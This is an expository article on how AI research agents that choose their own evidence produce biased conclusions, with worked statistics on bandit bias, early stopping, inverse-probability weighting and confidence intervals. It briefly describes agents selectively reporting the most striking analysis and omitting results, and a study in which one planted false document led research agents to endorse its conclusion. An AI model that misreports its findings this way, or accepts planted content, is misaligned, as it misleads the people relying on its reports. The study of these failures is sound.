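# Biased Conclusions from Agents That Choose Which Evidence to Gather

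## How choosing the evidence can bias a conclusion

An agent that gathers its own evidence usually decides what to look at next based on what it has already found. This is called adaptive collection. For example, a doctor orders a second test because of the first result, a trial committee halts a study when one treatment is doing better, and an AI research assistant rewrites its search query after reading an abstract. Statisticians have studied adaptive collection since the 1930s, mostly in clinical trials. AI agents sold as "deep research" tools also work this way.

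Such an agent chooses what evidence to gather based on the results it has already seen. A statistical method designed for a fixed collection plan can then give a wrong answer, even when every observation is true. The size of the error depends on the collection policy, which is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick its next observation and decide whether to continue.

### One question, five decisions

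Suppose someone asks an AI agent whether a treatment works. The agent searches the medical literature, opens some of the papers, requests patient records in batches from several clinics, analyses them, and writes a report with citations. Suppose too that the papers were written honestly, the records are accurate, and every citation supports its sentence. The report can still be misleading, because the agent chose which documents to open, which clinics to sample, what to look for in the records, when to stop, and which analysis to report.

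Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Search Shapes Conclusions* how an early supporting paper can lead an agent to issue similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before it finds any counterevidence. They compare what the agent read with the candidate pool, the full set of documents it could have examined, which is fixed before the audit. The order of the results alone can change what an agent opens. When they ranked the same documents in two different ways, three quarters of paired runs had opened different sequences of documents by the fourth search. A citation check cannot catch this problem because it only compares a sentence with its cited source and does not cover the papers the agent never opened.

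An agent that requests more records from clinics with good early results will tend to underestimate the clinics' averages. If a clinic's first records look poor by chance, the agent may move on, leaving that clinic's average too low. If they look good by chance, the agent requests more records, which pull the average back towards the truth. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove that this downward bias occurs under any rule that samples a source more when its results are better, provided that the stopping time and the source under study do not depend on the data. The size of the bias depends on how closely a source's average and its number of samples move together.

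The agent compares treated and untreated patients in the records and finds little difference. It then notices a hint of benefit among the older patients and tests for that benefit in the same patients. This is a poor check because any chance variation that produced the hint also affects the test. A proper check would have used data from new patients.

Stopping a study early loses the evidence it would have gathered later, including evidence about outcomes other than the one that prompted the stop. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, describe a trial of vitamin E in premature newborns that investigators stopped at about half the planned enrolment because an early analysis showed less bleeding inside the skull. A later synthesis of the evidence found that vitamin E raises the risk of sepsis, which the shortened trial had not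 detected.

The write-up is the last step that can introduce bias. If the agent ran several analyses and reports only the most striking, it reports the one most inflated by chance. For example, if twenty independent results are pure noise around a true effect of zero, the largest will be, on average, nearly two standard deviations above zero (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely results scatter).

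These distortions differ in direction. Shin and colleagues show that favouring sources that look good pushes an average down, while stopping on good results or choosing the source that looks best pushes it up. When an agent does all of these, the net error can have either sign, so a reader cannot correct the conclusion by subtracting a standard amount.

### Estimates, bias and p-values

An estimate is a number calculated from data as a guess at an unknown quantity, such as the difference in recovery rates between treated and untreated patients. Chance makes any single estimate somewhat wrong. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the estimates from many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the search for evidence and the decision to stop. It equals that average minus the true value.

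An example in Shin and colleagues, restated here with a coin, shows how large the bias can be even when every observation is correct. Someone tosses a fair coin until the first head, then reports the share of tosses that came up heads. Half the time the first toss is a head and the report is 100%. A quarter of the time the first head comes on the second toss and the report is 50%, an eighth of the time it comes on the third and the report is about 33%, and so on. The average report is about 69%, although the coin lands heads half the time. The decision to stop on a head causes the entire bias of 19 percentage points.

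A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect and the analysis had been fixed in advance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) gives the example of a reading app tested on two groups of 100 pupils, with a p-value of 0.034. If the app did nothing and the study kept to its plan, about 3 in 100 such studies would show a difference at least that large in either direction. This does not mean that the app has a 97% chance of working.

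The false positive rate is how often a test reports an effect when there is none. Researchers who report an effect whenever the p-value falls below 0.05 will have a false positive rate of at most 5%, if they fixed their plan before seeing the data. If an agent instead picks its test after looking at the data, or stops collecting data as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, its false positive rate can exceed 5% even when its arithmetic is correct.

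### Two things people mean by "biased"

A procedure is biased in the sense just given if its average estimate differs from the treatment's true effect, which is held fixed. People also call a reasoner biased when its beliefs differ from the truth on average across the many truths it thought possible. Explaining this second sense requires two more terms. A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to the possible truths before seeing the data. The posterior is the updated set, which the reasoner gets by multiplying each prior probability by the probability of the data under that truth and rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

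Senn (2008), in *Comment on Article by Gelman*, calls the two properties direct and inverse unbiasedness. An estimate $\hat\theta$ is directly unbiased if, for any given true value $\theta$, it equals that value on average, so that $E(\hat\theta \mid \theta) = \theta$, and inversely unbiased if the true value, given the estimate, equals the estimate on average, so that $E(\theta \mid \hat\theta) = \hat\theta$. The two properties look interchangeable, and Senn complains that confusion between them is widespread.

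Suppose that the true effects of many candidate treatments follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of one point, and that a study measures each effect with bell-shaped noise of the same size. The raw reading is unbiased for any given treatment, so if the true effect is two points, repeated studies average two. But among all the treatments whose study read two points, the true effects average only one, because modest effects with noise that raised the reading are more common than large effects. A Bayesian who uses that bell curve as a prior would therefore report one point, half the reading. Halving is correct on average across the treatments, but it is biased for a treatment whose true effect is two, since the halved readings from repeated studies average one.

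Which property matters depends on what the user needs. Someone who wants a guarantee about this treatment, whatever its true effect, needs the direct kind. An organisation that puts thousands of questions to the same agent may care more that, among all the effects reported as two points, the true average is about two. Gelman (2018) objects to treating direct unbiasedness as a goal in itself, because it has to hold even for true values that nobody finds plausible, and meeting that requirement distorts the estimate. A reader's comment under his post gives an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Suppose that events arrive at random at an unknown average rate, and someone counts exactly one. The only unbiased estimate of the square of the rate is then zero, but the rate can't be zero if an event has occurred.

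When statisticians say "bias" without a qualifier, they nearly always mean the direct kind. A failure of the inverse kind is called miscalibration. Adaptive collection can produce one without the other. The share of heads in the coin example is biased, yet a Bayesian who saw the same tosses would stay calibrated if their prior matched the real mix of coins. That condition is demanding, and Patra and Jha point out that Bayesian probabilities are only as good as the prior and the model behind them.

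### Collection, interpretation and reporting

A research report can go wrong when the agent collects evidence, interprets it, or chooses what to report. The collection policy covers four of the agent's five decisions, if the result of an analysis counts as something the agent gathers. The fifth decision, choosing which analysis to report, falls under selective reporting, where the agent leaves out something it found and may have understood correctly. Errors of interpretation occur when the agent has the evidence but misjudges what it supports.

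Agents can also reach false conclusions by misjudging the evidence they find. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) introduced a single credible-looking but false document into the workflow of several research agents. The average share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7%. In separate checks, other models consistently classified the same documents as misleading, which suggests that the agents could have rejected them. A better search policy might have found sound documents to offset the false one, but the basic failure was that the agents misjudged a document they already had.

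Citation errors are a separate problem, and they can occur even when the underlying claim has support. In one case in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), an agent cited a source for the claim that an accounting firm's investment in AI was roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. That source does not contain the percentage, but two other documents that the agent received and did not cite do. In the treatment report, by contrast, the citations are all sound but the selection of papers is lopsided.

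Selective reporting also happens before the agent starts gathering evidence. Patra and Jha cite a comparison of ordinary psychology articles with Registered Reports, which journals accept on the strength of the study plan before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. The comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from unpublished failures and how much from flexible analysis. Either way, an agent that read every published paper on its treatment and weighed each one fairly could still be too optimistic. The audit by Xiao and colleagues measures whether a search represents a given candidate pool, not whether the answer is true.

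Each of the three errors takes a different check to detect. A careful second reader can test the interpretation by reading the opened documents and seeing whether she reaches the same conclusion. Comparing the report with the trace log can reveal omitted results. The trace log is the complete record of the agent's queries, tool calls, code, results and intermediate outputs. Neither check will find a paper that the agent never opened, because that requires knowing what else was in the pool.

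### Why collect adaptively at all

An agent could avoid much of this bias by deciding what to read and how to analyze it before it starts. But this would make it a worse researcher, because it could not follow a reference to a trial that contradicts the first paper it read, and it would keep collecting records long after the answer was clear.

The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline that regulators from several regions wrote together, lists three advantages of adaptive trials. A trial that can stop early can expose fewer people to an inferior control treatment. An adaptive trial can also have a better chance of detecting a real effect for the same expected number of participants. Finally, researchers can learn more about the treatment. For example, a trial that picks between two doses partway through may leave less doubt about which has the better balance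 of benefit and risk, while still testing whether the chosen dose works. *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (2019) describes a fixed trial of AZT, a drug meant to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Equal allocation put 239 women on the drug and 238 on a placebo, and because the drug worked, the women on the placebo missed an effective treatment.

The oldest adaptive idea in clinical trials is to steer patients towards the better treatment while the trial runs. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, trace it to William Thompson, who in 1933 proposed allocating patients according to the posterior probability that each treatment was the better one. They also describe its most notorious use, a 1985 trial of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing. The trial assigned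 babies by draws from an urn whose contents changed with each outcome, so that a success made that treatment more likely to be drawn again. The one baby who received conventional care died, and the eleven who received ECMO lived. The rule worked as its designers intended for the babies in the trial, but the comparison rested on a single control patient. That imbalance was one motive for a second trial, which used fixed randomisation.

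Researchers still dispute whether such rules reliably help patients. In simulations by Peter Thall and colleagues of a trial with at most 200 patients, Thompson's method had up to a 43% chance of assigning over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one. Robertson and colleagues reply that this result is specific to one rule and scenario, and that other adaptive rules may behave differently. Adaptive allocation can also require a larger trial to reach the same statistical power, which reduces its benefit.

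Trial statisticians can accept adaptation because they know the rule it follows. Under the draft guideline, a design counts as adaptive only if the protocol sets out the possible changes before the trial starts, and sponsors should specify the timing of each interim look, the anticipated rule for acting on it and the method of analysis. The analysis has to account for the rule, because a conventional test can more than double the false positive rate in a trial that adjusts its size to the effect seen so far. The agent with the treatment question writes no such protocol. A language model chooses what evidence to collect based on the text it has read so far, so anyone who wants to correct the agent's conclusion by the same methods must first find out how likely it was to make the choices it did.

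## Averages from sources the agent chose to revisit

One of the agent's simplest decisions is which source to revisit. For example, it may request more records from the clinics with good early results. An example with only two sources and three draws can show how such choices affect the averages.

Suppose sources A and B each give a 1 or a 0 with equal probability, like two clinics where half the patients recover. The agent draws once from each, then draws again from whichever gave the higher result, tossing a coin if they tied. The table lists the four equally likely pairs of first draws and the expected averages after the third draw.

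| First draws (A, B) | Third draw from | Average of A | Average of the better-looking source | All three draws pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | A or B | 0.875 | 1 | 0.833 |
| 0, 0 | A or B | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| Mean of the four | | **0.4375** | **0.6875** | **0.5** |

Source A averages 0.4375 over repeated runs, although its true average is 0.5, and the same is true of B. The whole gap comes from the top two rows. When A leads with a 1, the agent draws from it again, which lowers A's average to 0.75 on average. When A trails with a 0, the agent draws from B instead and A stays at 0, whereas another draw from A would have raised it to 0.25 on average. This shortfall of 0.25 occurs in one run out of four, so the bias is 0.0625.

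The better-looking source averages 0.6875 because the agent picks it after seeing the results. It is A in some runs and B in others, and tends to be whichever had the luckier draws. If the agent had stopped after two draws, the higher of the two would have averaged 0.75, so going back to the leader reduces the exaggeration a little.

The pooled average is right because the agent always makes three draws and each has an expected value of 0.5, whichever source it comes from. This depends on the two sources having the same true average. If one clinic really were better, the agent would draw from it more often and the pooled figure would be biased towards that clinic's average.

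### The covariance identity

A short derivation gives the bias of a single source under any such rule. Let $N$ be the number of draws from the source, $S$ the sum of their results, $\mu$ the true average and $\hat\mu = S/N$ the average that the agent computes. The agent decides to draw before it sees the result, so each draw adds $\mu$ to the sum on average, whatever came earlier. Hence

$$E[S] = \mu\,E[N].$$

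Shin and colleagues prove that this holds even when the results decide when to stop, as long as the expected number of draws is finite. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. Since $\hat\mu N = S$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N) = E[S] - E[\hat\mu]\,E[N] = \mu\,E[N] - E[\hat\mu]\,E[N],$$

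and dividing by $E[N]$ gives

$$E[\hat\mu] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{E[N]}.$$

In the example, A gets one or two draws with equal probability, so $E[N] = 1.5$ and $E[S] = 0.75$. The covariance is $0.75 - 0.4375 \times 1.5 = 0.09375$, and dividing by 1.5 gives the bias of 0.0625 again.

If a user pooled the results of a thousand runs, dividing the total number of 1s from A by the total number of draws from A would therefore give about 0.5, the correct value. The error comes from giving every run's average the same weight, because the low averages mostly come from runs with one draw. The agent draws less from A after a bad start, so low averages are corrected less than high ones. A user who has only one run cannot pool results this way.

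The same identity applies to tossing a coin until the first head. Shorter runs have higher shares of heads, so the covariance between run length and share of heads is negative and the bias is positive. The covariance is about −0.386 and the expected number of tosses is two, so the bias is +0.386/2, the 19 percentage points found earlier.

### Which way the bias goes

Statisticians study this kind of sampling as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved that every source's average is biased downward or unbiased if the rule for choosing sources meets two conditions. First, if the rule picks a source, it would also have picked that source with a higher average, other things equal. Second, if the rule passes over a source, that source's results don't affect which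 of the others it picks. Several standard bandit rules meet both conditions, including the greedy rule, which always draws from the source with the highest average so far.

They also give exact formulas for the bias after three greedy draws from two sources of 1s and 0s with true averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, where the first source wins ties. The bias of the first source's sample average is $-\tfrac12\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$, which is −1/16 when both true averages are 1/2. The bias of the second's is $-\tfrac12\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1)$. With true averages of 0.9 and 0.8, the better source is underestimated more, by 0.036 on average compared with 0.008 for the worse one.

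The bias can be as large as the differences an agent is looking for. Nie and colleagues simulated two sources with bell-shaped distributions, true averages of 1.0 and 0.75, and a standard deviation of 1. After eight draws, they found biases between −0.25 and −0.29 under three different rules for choosing a source. The greedy rule still had a bias of −0.2 after a thousand draws, because it can drop a source early and never return to it.

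Shin and colleagues object that the title of that paper misleads practitioners. The theorem covers a source and a time that the analyst chose in advance. In practice, people often stop when the results look clear and then report the average of the winning source, and both habits push that average up.

To separate these effects, they imagine a table of every result each source would ever give, then raise one entry for one source and leave the rest alone. If the agent would then draw from that source more often, its sampling favours high results, which biases the source's average down. If the agent would stop sooner, or be more likely to report that source, this biases the average up. Each conclusion assumes that, of the three decisions (where to sample, when to stop and what to report), the other two don't depend on the results.

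When the choices of which source to sample, when to stop and which source to report all depend on the results, the direction of the bias has to be worked out for each rule. Shin and colleagues do this for lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best source. It stops when the number of draws from one source exceeds a set multiple of the draws from all the others combined, and it reports that source. They prove that the reported average is always biased upwards, even though favouring the leading source would by itself bias it downwards.

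Averages for discarded options can have the opposite bias. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe a company that tests several prototypes of an online service and keeps each one whose average revenue crosses an upper boundary. A prototype's average is too high over all possible outcomes, but too low among the runs that end in rejection. The rejected prototypes are therefore better than they look, although the overall bias might lead a manager to infer that they are worse. An agent that reports averages for the clinics or treatments it gave up on would mislead its reader in the same way.

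### How large the bias is under UCB1

The identity gives the size of the bias only to someone who knows the covariance, and that depends on the rule. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated it for a family of rules that includes UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm whose initials stand for "upper confidence bound". UCB1 first draws once from every source. At each later step $t$ it computes for every source the score

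$$\bar{x} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the source's average so far and $n$ its number of draws, and it draws from the source with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for sources with few draws. It grows slowly with time, so UCB1 eventually returns to a source that started badly.

The natural yardstick for the bias is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average of that many draws. The bias in standard errors is the standardised bias. Suppose that $m$ sources tie for best and that single results have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. After $T$ draws in total, the standardised bias of each tied source is approximately

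$$-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\log T}}.$$

The bias, measured in standard errors, shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log T}$, where $T$ is the number of draws. With three tied sources and a standard deviation of 0.99, the formula gives a bias of 0.18 standard errors after a thousand draws and 0.13 after a million.

For an inferior source, the standardised bias falls at the same slow rate in $T$ and is slightly larger. But UCB1 draws from an inferior source only about $\log T$ times, so the small sample is the bigger problem, and the bias falls quickly relative to the source's own number of draws. A tied source receives a fixed share of all draws and still has a noticeable bias, which is why Wang and colleagues treat ties as the worst case. A single best source has almost no bias, because UCB1 soon draws from it nearly all the time, whatever its latest results. Exact ties may be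 rare in practice, but the paper conjectures, without proof, that sources with nearly equal averages behave like tied ones.

A larger bonus would reduce the bias, because the agent's choices would depend less on the latest results. But the agent would also draw more often from inferior sources. Bandit researchers measure this effect with regret, the expected total lost compared with always drawing from the best source. In a clinical trial, regret would be the expected number of recoveries lost by giving patients the worse treatment. Within this family of rules, if at least one source is inferior, the standardised bias times the square root of the regret approaches a constant, so halving the bias multiplies the regret by about four.

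The bias also distorts tests. Suppose an analyst tests whether a source's true average is below a benchmark when it actually equals the benchmark. With three tied sources and UCB1 choosing the draws, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 6.8% after a thousand draws and about 6.6% after ten thousand. A test for an average above the benchmark gives a positive result too rarely. In a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, the excess and the shortfall roughly cancel, so the false positive rate stays close to 5% even though the estimate is still too low.

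Wang and colleagues propose shifting the cut-off of a one-sided test by the standardised bias. This requires the standard deviation and the number of tied sources, and an analyst would normally have to estimate both. Their proof for the tests assumes bell-shaped results. Weighting each draw by its selection probability does not help with UCB1, because it picks its next source without randomness.

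Nie and colleagues tested two remedies that someone has to build in before collection starts. In data splitting, the agent takes two draws at each step, using one to decide where to go next and keeping the other for the estimate. The held-out average is unbiased but uses only half the data. In their small experiments, its mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) was 1% to 35% higher than that of the ordinary average. The second method adds random noise to the agent's choices, then finds the values of the true averages that best fit the data given those choices. In the same experiments, it removed at least 82% of the bias and also lowered the error. But it requires the exact collection policy, which nobody can write down for a typical language-model agent.

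### The hot stove effect

If the agent acts on the wrong number instead of only reporting it, the error can last, because the agent stops collecting the evidence that would correct it. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name refers to a story, retold in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, about a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and may never go near another one, even a cold one.

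Denrell and March show that repeating what has worked leads learners to avoid risky and unfamiliar options, a pattern psychologists often attribute to temperament. A risky option has more variable results, so it is more likely to look bad in the first few tries, and the learner then drops it. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the effect, but the learner also stays longer with options that really are bad.

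Denrell's *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) applies the idea to impressions of other people. People meet someone less often after a bad first impression, so bad impressions last longer than good ones. Bad impressions change more readily among people who have to keep meeting.

A learner's average can be biased even if the learner never avoids the option altogether. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner takes two draws from a normally distributed source with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the average of those draws is positive, the learner takes ten more, and otherwise only one more. A first average of +1 shrinks to 1/6 on average, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Across learners, the final average has a mean of −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. The bias grows in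 proportion to the standard deviation, which fits the finding about risky options.

More data will not necessarily remove this bias. In *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) consider an agent that draws once from a source and abandons it if the result is among the most extreme 5%. Otherwise, the agent keeps drawing from that source forever. The expected number of draws grows without limit as the run gets longer, yet in 5% of runs the source's average stays at a single extreme reading. The average is certain to converge to the source's true mean only if the number of draws grows without limit in every run.

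Experiments with people partly support the mechanism. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) asked participants to draw balls from two bags with identical contents. The experiment took 12 of the first 16 draws from one bag and 4 from the other, to suggest that one bag was better. Participants believed the computer had picked these draws at random, and afterward they chose for themselves. The false preference persisted in both their choices and their estimates of the odds when the balls could only lose them money, but no lasting bias appeared when the balls could only win them money.

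Missing feedback is only one reason people are slow to return to an option. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* compares reactions to an option that improves over time with reactions to one that gets worse. Participants who saw only the result of their own choice picked the better option 44% of the time when the changing option improved and 67% when it got worse. When participants also saw what the other option would have paid, the gap narrowed to 52% versus 64%. The hot stove effect can't explain the remaining gap, because these participants saw what both options paid.

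### Feedback in predictive policing

A collection policy can also make the agent fix on one source, with much larger consequences. Predictive policing systems use past crime records to decide where to send officers, who then add to the records by finding crime in the places they visit. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues model this with an urn that contains balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

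If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the share of patrols eventually settles at a random value, with every split from 0% to 100% equally likely. No one could tell from the records that the rates are the same. If the rates are instead 10% and 11%, an officer who patrolled in proportion to crime would visit the second neighbourhood about 52% of the time. In the model, the share of patrols there approaches 100%, because each visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball, each added ball makes another visit more likely, and nothing counteracts this feedback.

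The system counts crimes found but ignores how many visits it took to find them, which is a different error from the bias of an average. Crimes per visit would have been a far better guide, even with the small downward bias caused by favouring high results.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that makes up for the missing denominator. If the system sends the officer to one neighbourhood 90% of the time, it should discard 90% of the crime records from there and 10% of those from the other. Let $p$ be the share of patrols in neighbourhood A, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the two crime rates. The chance of adding a record is then $p\,\lambda_A(1-p)$ for A and $(1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p$ for B. The ratio of these chances is $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$ for any $p$ between 0 and 1, so the urn moves towards the true proportions. This correction is a variant of inverse-probability weighting.

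They tested the correction in simulations with data from Oakland, California, using estimated drug use as the true crime rate. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first area. The uncorrected urn sent all of them there, while the corrected one settled near the right share. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it. The researchers then filtered the input to PredPol, a commercial system, in the same way, without changing the system itself. Its predictions had fluctuated wildly from run to run. With the filter, they were still noisy but varied around the correct ratio.

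All of this assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in each area. Ensign and colleagues note that real crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, which may make the correction fail. The correction also works only while officers keep visiting both neighbourhoods, because discarding surplus records from one area doesn't produce any records for an area nobody patrols.

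## Weighting observations by their chance of being collected

If an agent is four times as likely to open one document as another, an analyst who knows this can compensate by counting the less likely one four times as heavily. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, weights each observation in proportion to one divided by its selection probability, which is the chance that the collection policy would pick it at that step, given the history. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes the method as standard for adaptive designs.

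Suppose the candidate pool holds four documents about a treatment. Two support it and score +1, and two oppose it and score −1, so the pool average is 0. The agent opens one document, choosing each supporting document with probability 0.4 and each opposing one with probability 0.1. It opens a supporting document 80% of the time, so the expected raw score is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6.

To correct this, the analyst divides the score by $4p$, where $p$ is the probability of selecting the opened document. A supporting document then counts as 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625 and an opposing one as −1/(4 × 0.1) = −2.5. The expected result is 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which is the true pool average.

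This works for any pool. With $N$ documents, document $i$ has score $Y_i$ and selection probability $p_i$, and the probabilities cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \cdot \frac{Y_i}{N p_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i.$$

The cancellation requires overlap, the condition that every relevant document has a positive selection probability.

The same holds at each step of an adaptive search, as long as $p_i$ is the probability given everything the agent has seen so far. To estimate the average of a source, such as a clinic, the analyst divides each result from it by the probability of sampling that source at that step, adds up the weighted results and divides by the total number of steps. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, point out that the number of steps is fixed in advance. An ordinary average divides by the number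 of draws from the source, which depends on its early results, and this dependence causes the downward bias described earlier.

### The cost in variance

In the example, the weighted estimate averages to the true value of 0 across runs, but any single run gives either 0.625 or −2.5, and −2.5 isn't a possible pool average. Weighting also raises the standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.25. The raw score is always exactly 1 away from the truth, so for a single document, weighting removes the bias but increases the root-mean-square error from 1 to 1.25.

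The weighted average becomes more accurate than the raw average from the third pick onward, if the agent picks with the same probabilities each time and may pick the same document again. After $n$ picks, the mean squared error is $1.56/n$ for the weighted average and $0.36 + 0.64/n$ for the raw average. The 0.36 is the squared bias, which does not shrink as $n$ grows.

Real searches can be too short for weighting to reduce error. Xiao and colleagues tested it on four-round searches of medical studies, with scores between −1 and 1. The weighted estimate differed from the pool average by 0.188 on average, while the plain average of the opened documents differed by 0.174. Their own estimator therefore applies only part of the correction.

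A designer can keep the weights from becoming very large by preventing very small selection probabilities. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns tests of how a neural network works internally, mixes the agent's preferred choices with draws from the target distribution. If a share $1-\alpha$ of the choices comes from the target distribution, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. In the four-document example, making half of the choices uniformly at random would raise the probability of each opposing document from 0.1 to 0.175. The standard deviation of the weighted score would fall from 1.25 to about 1.05, but the agent would follow its own judgement only half the time.

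### Adding a prediction for every document

Predictions can also reduce the variance. The analyst predicts the score of every document in the pool before the agent opens any, then uses the opened document to correct the predictions. Let $m_i$ be the prediction for document $i$ and $\bar m$ the average prediction over the pool. If the agent opens document $J$, the estimate is

$$\bar m + \frac{Y_J - m_J}{N p_J}.$$

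The second term is the prediction error on the opened document, divided by the probability of selecting that document. Statisticians call the full estimator the augmented inverse-probability-weighted, or doubly robust, estimator. The table shows the results for the four documents under different predictions.

| Predictions (supporting, opposing) | Estimate if a supporting document is opened | Estimate if an opposing document is opened | Expected estimate | Standard deviation |
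|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.625 | −2.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| +0.5, −0.5 | 0.31 | −1.25 | 0 | 0.63 |
| +1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, +1 | 1 | −4 | 0 | 2 |

Good predictions shrink the variance and perfect ones eliminate it. The last row assumes that every document supports the treatment, which is badly wrong, yet the expected estimate is still 0. The weighted error averages

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,\frac{Y_i - m_i}{N p_i} = \bar Y - \bar m,$$

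where $\bar Y$ is the true pool average. Adding $\bar m$ gives $\bar Y$ whatever the predictions were. Correct selection probabilities are therefore enough to remove the bias, and a poor prediction only makes the estimate noisier.

The predictions must not use the result they are meant to predict. Hadad and colleagues update their predictions at every step, using only earlier results.

The method is called "doubly robust" because the estimate also stays unbiased when the weights are wrong, as long as the predictions are right on average. This second safeguard is harder to rely on with an AI agent, because its developer can record the selection probabilities but can't guarantee accurate predictions for documents that nobody has scored.

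### Why the confidence interval can still mislead

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated runs. The usual method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that estimates from repeated runs follow a bell curve, and that the curve's width can be estimated from the data. If the estimator is unbiased, its estimates average out to the true value across runs, but either assumption can still fail.

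Suppose the agent in the four-document example picks ten times, again with repeats allowed. In about 11% of runs it opens only supporting documents. Every weighted score is then 0.625, so the interval shrinks to that single point and misses the true value, which is 0. The interval should miss the true value in 5% of runs, but it misses in at least 11%.

Longer runs fix that failure, but adaptive collection can cause another, because early luck affects how precise the later data will be. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) gives an example with two equally good sources. The agent samples both with equal probability for a short period, then picks the source with the higher average with a probability of, say, 0.9 and the other with a probability of 0.1.

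Suppose source A's true average is 0. Weighting multiplies the variance of each later draw by 1/0.9, or about 1.1, if A wins the early phase, and by 10 if A loses. Over many runs, half of the estimates follow a narrow bell curve and half follow one three times as wide. An interval based on the average variance would miss the true value in about 14% of the runs where A lost and almost never in the others, for a total of about 7% of all runs.

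In this simple case, the analyst could estimate the variance from the run, since nearly all the draws share one selection probability. This variance estimate is less reliable when the agent keeps adapting, because the results that change the estimate also change later selection probabilities. Hadad and colleagues simulated three equally good sources under a version of Thompson's method. Even after 100,000 draws, the distribution of the unbiased estimate divided by its estimated standard error was far from bell-shaped.

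### Repairing the interval

Hadad and colleagues fix the interval by adding a second set of weights. Let $\Gamma_t$ be the doubly robust estimate of a source's average from step $t$ alone, and $e_t$ the probability of sampling that source at that step. The final estimate is

$$\frac{\sum_t h_t\,\Gamma_t}{\sum_t h_t}, \qquad \text{for example with } h_t = \sqrt{e_t}.$$

With a good prediction, the variance of $\Gamma_t$ is proportional to $1/e_t$. Multiplying $\Gamma_t$ by $\sqrt{e_t}$ makes the variance the same at every step of every run. A result that the agent had a 10% chance of collecting is then multiplied by about 3.2 instead of 10. The sum of the weights varies between runs, which introduces a small bias that disappears in long runs.

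In their simulations, the new intervals had roughly the right coverage, even when the worst source received only about 50 of the 100,000 draws. They recommend a variant that discounts unlikely draws more heavily and gives narrower intervals. Both versions require known selection probabilities that don't fall towards zero too fast, and a run length fixed in advance.

*Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) proposes a simpler method for agents that collect data in batches, such as requesting 25 patient records at a time. The selection probabilities may change between batches but stay constant within each one. The analyst compares the two sources within each batch and divides the difference by its standard error, which gives one standardised score per batch. If the sources are equally good and the batches are large, each score follows the same bell curve whatever happened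 in earlier batches. The analyst can therefore add the scores and divide the total by the square root of the number of batches to get a valid test.

The calculation uses only the results and the number of draws from each source in each batch, so it doesn't need logged probabilities. The policy must still keep sampling both sources. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with Hadad's weights in simulations with batches of 25:

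- With up to about 300 observations in total, the batch method controlled the false positive rate more reliably.
- From about 500 observations, Hadad's weights also had the correct false positive rate and were slightly better at detecting real differences.
- When the results of both sources drifted over time but the difference between them stayed constant, the batch method kept the correct false positive rate. The other methods have no such guarantee.

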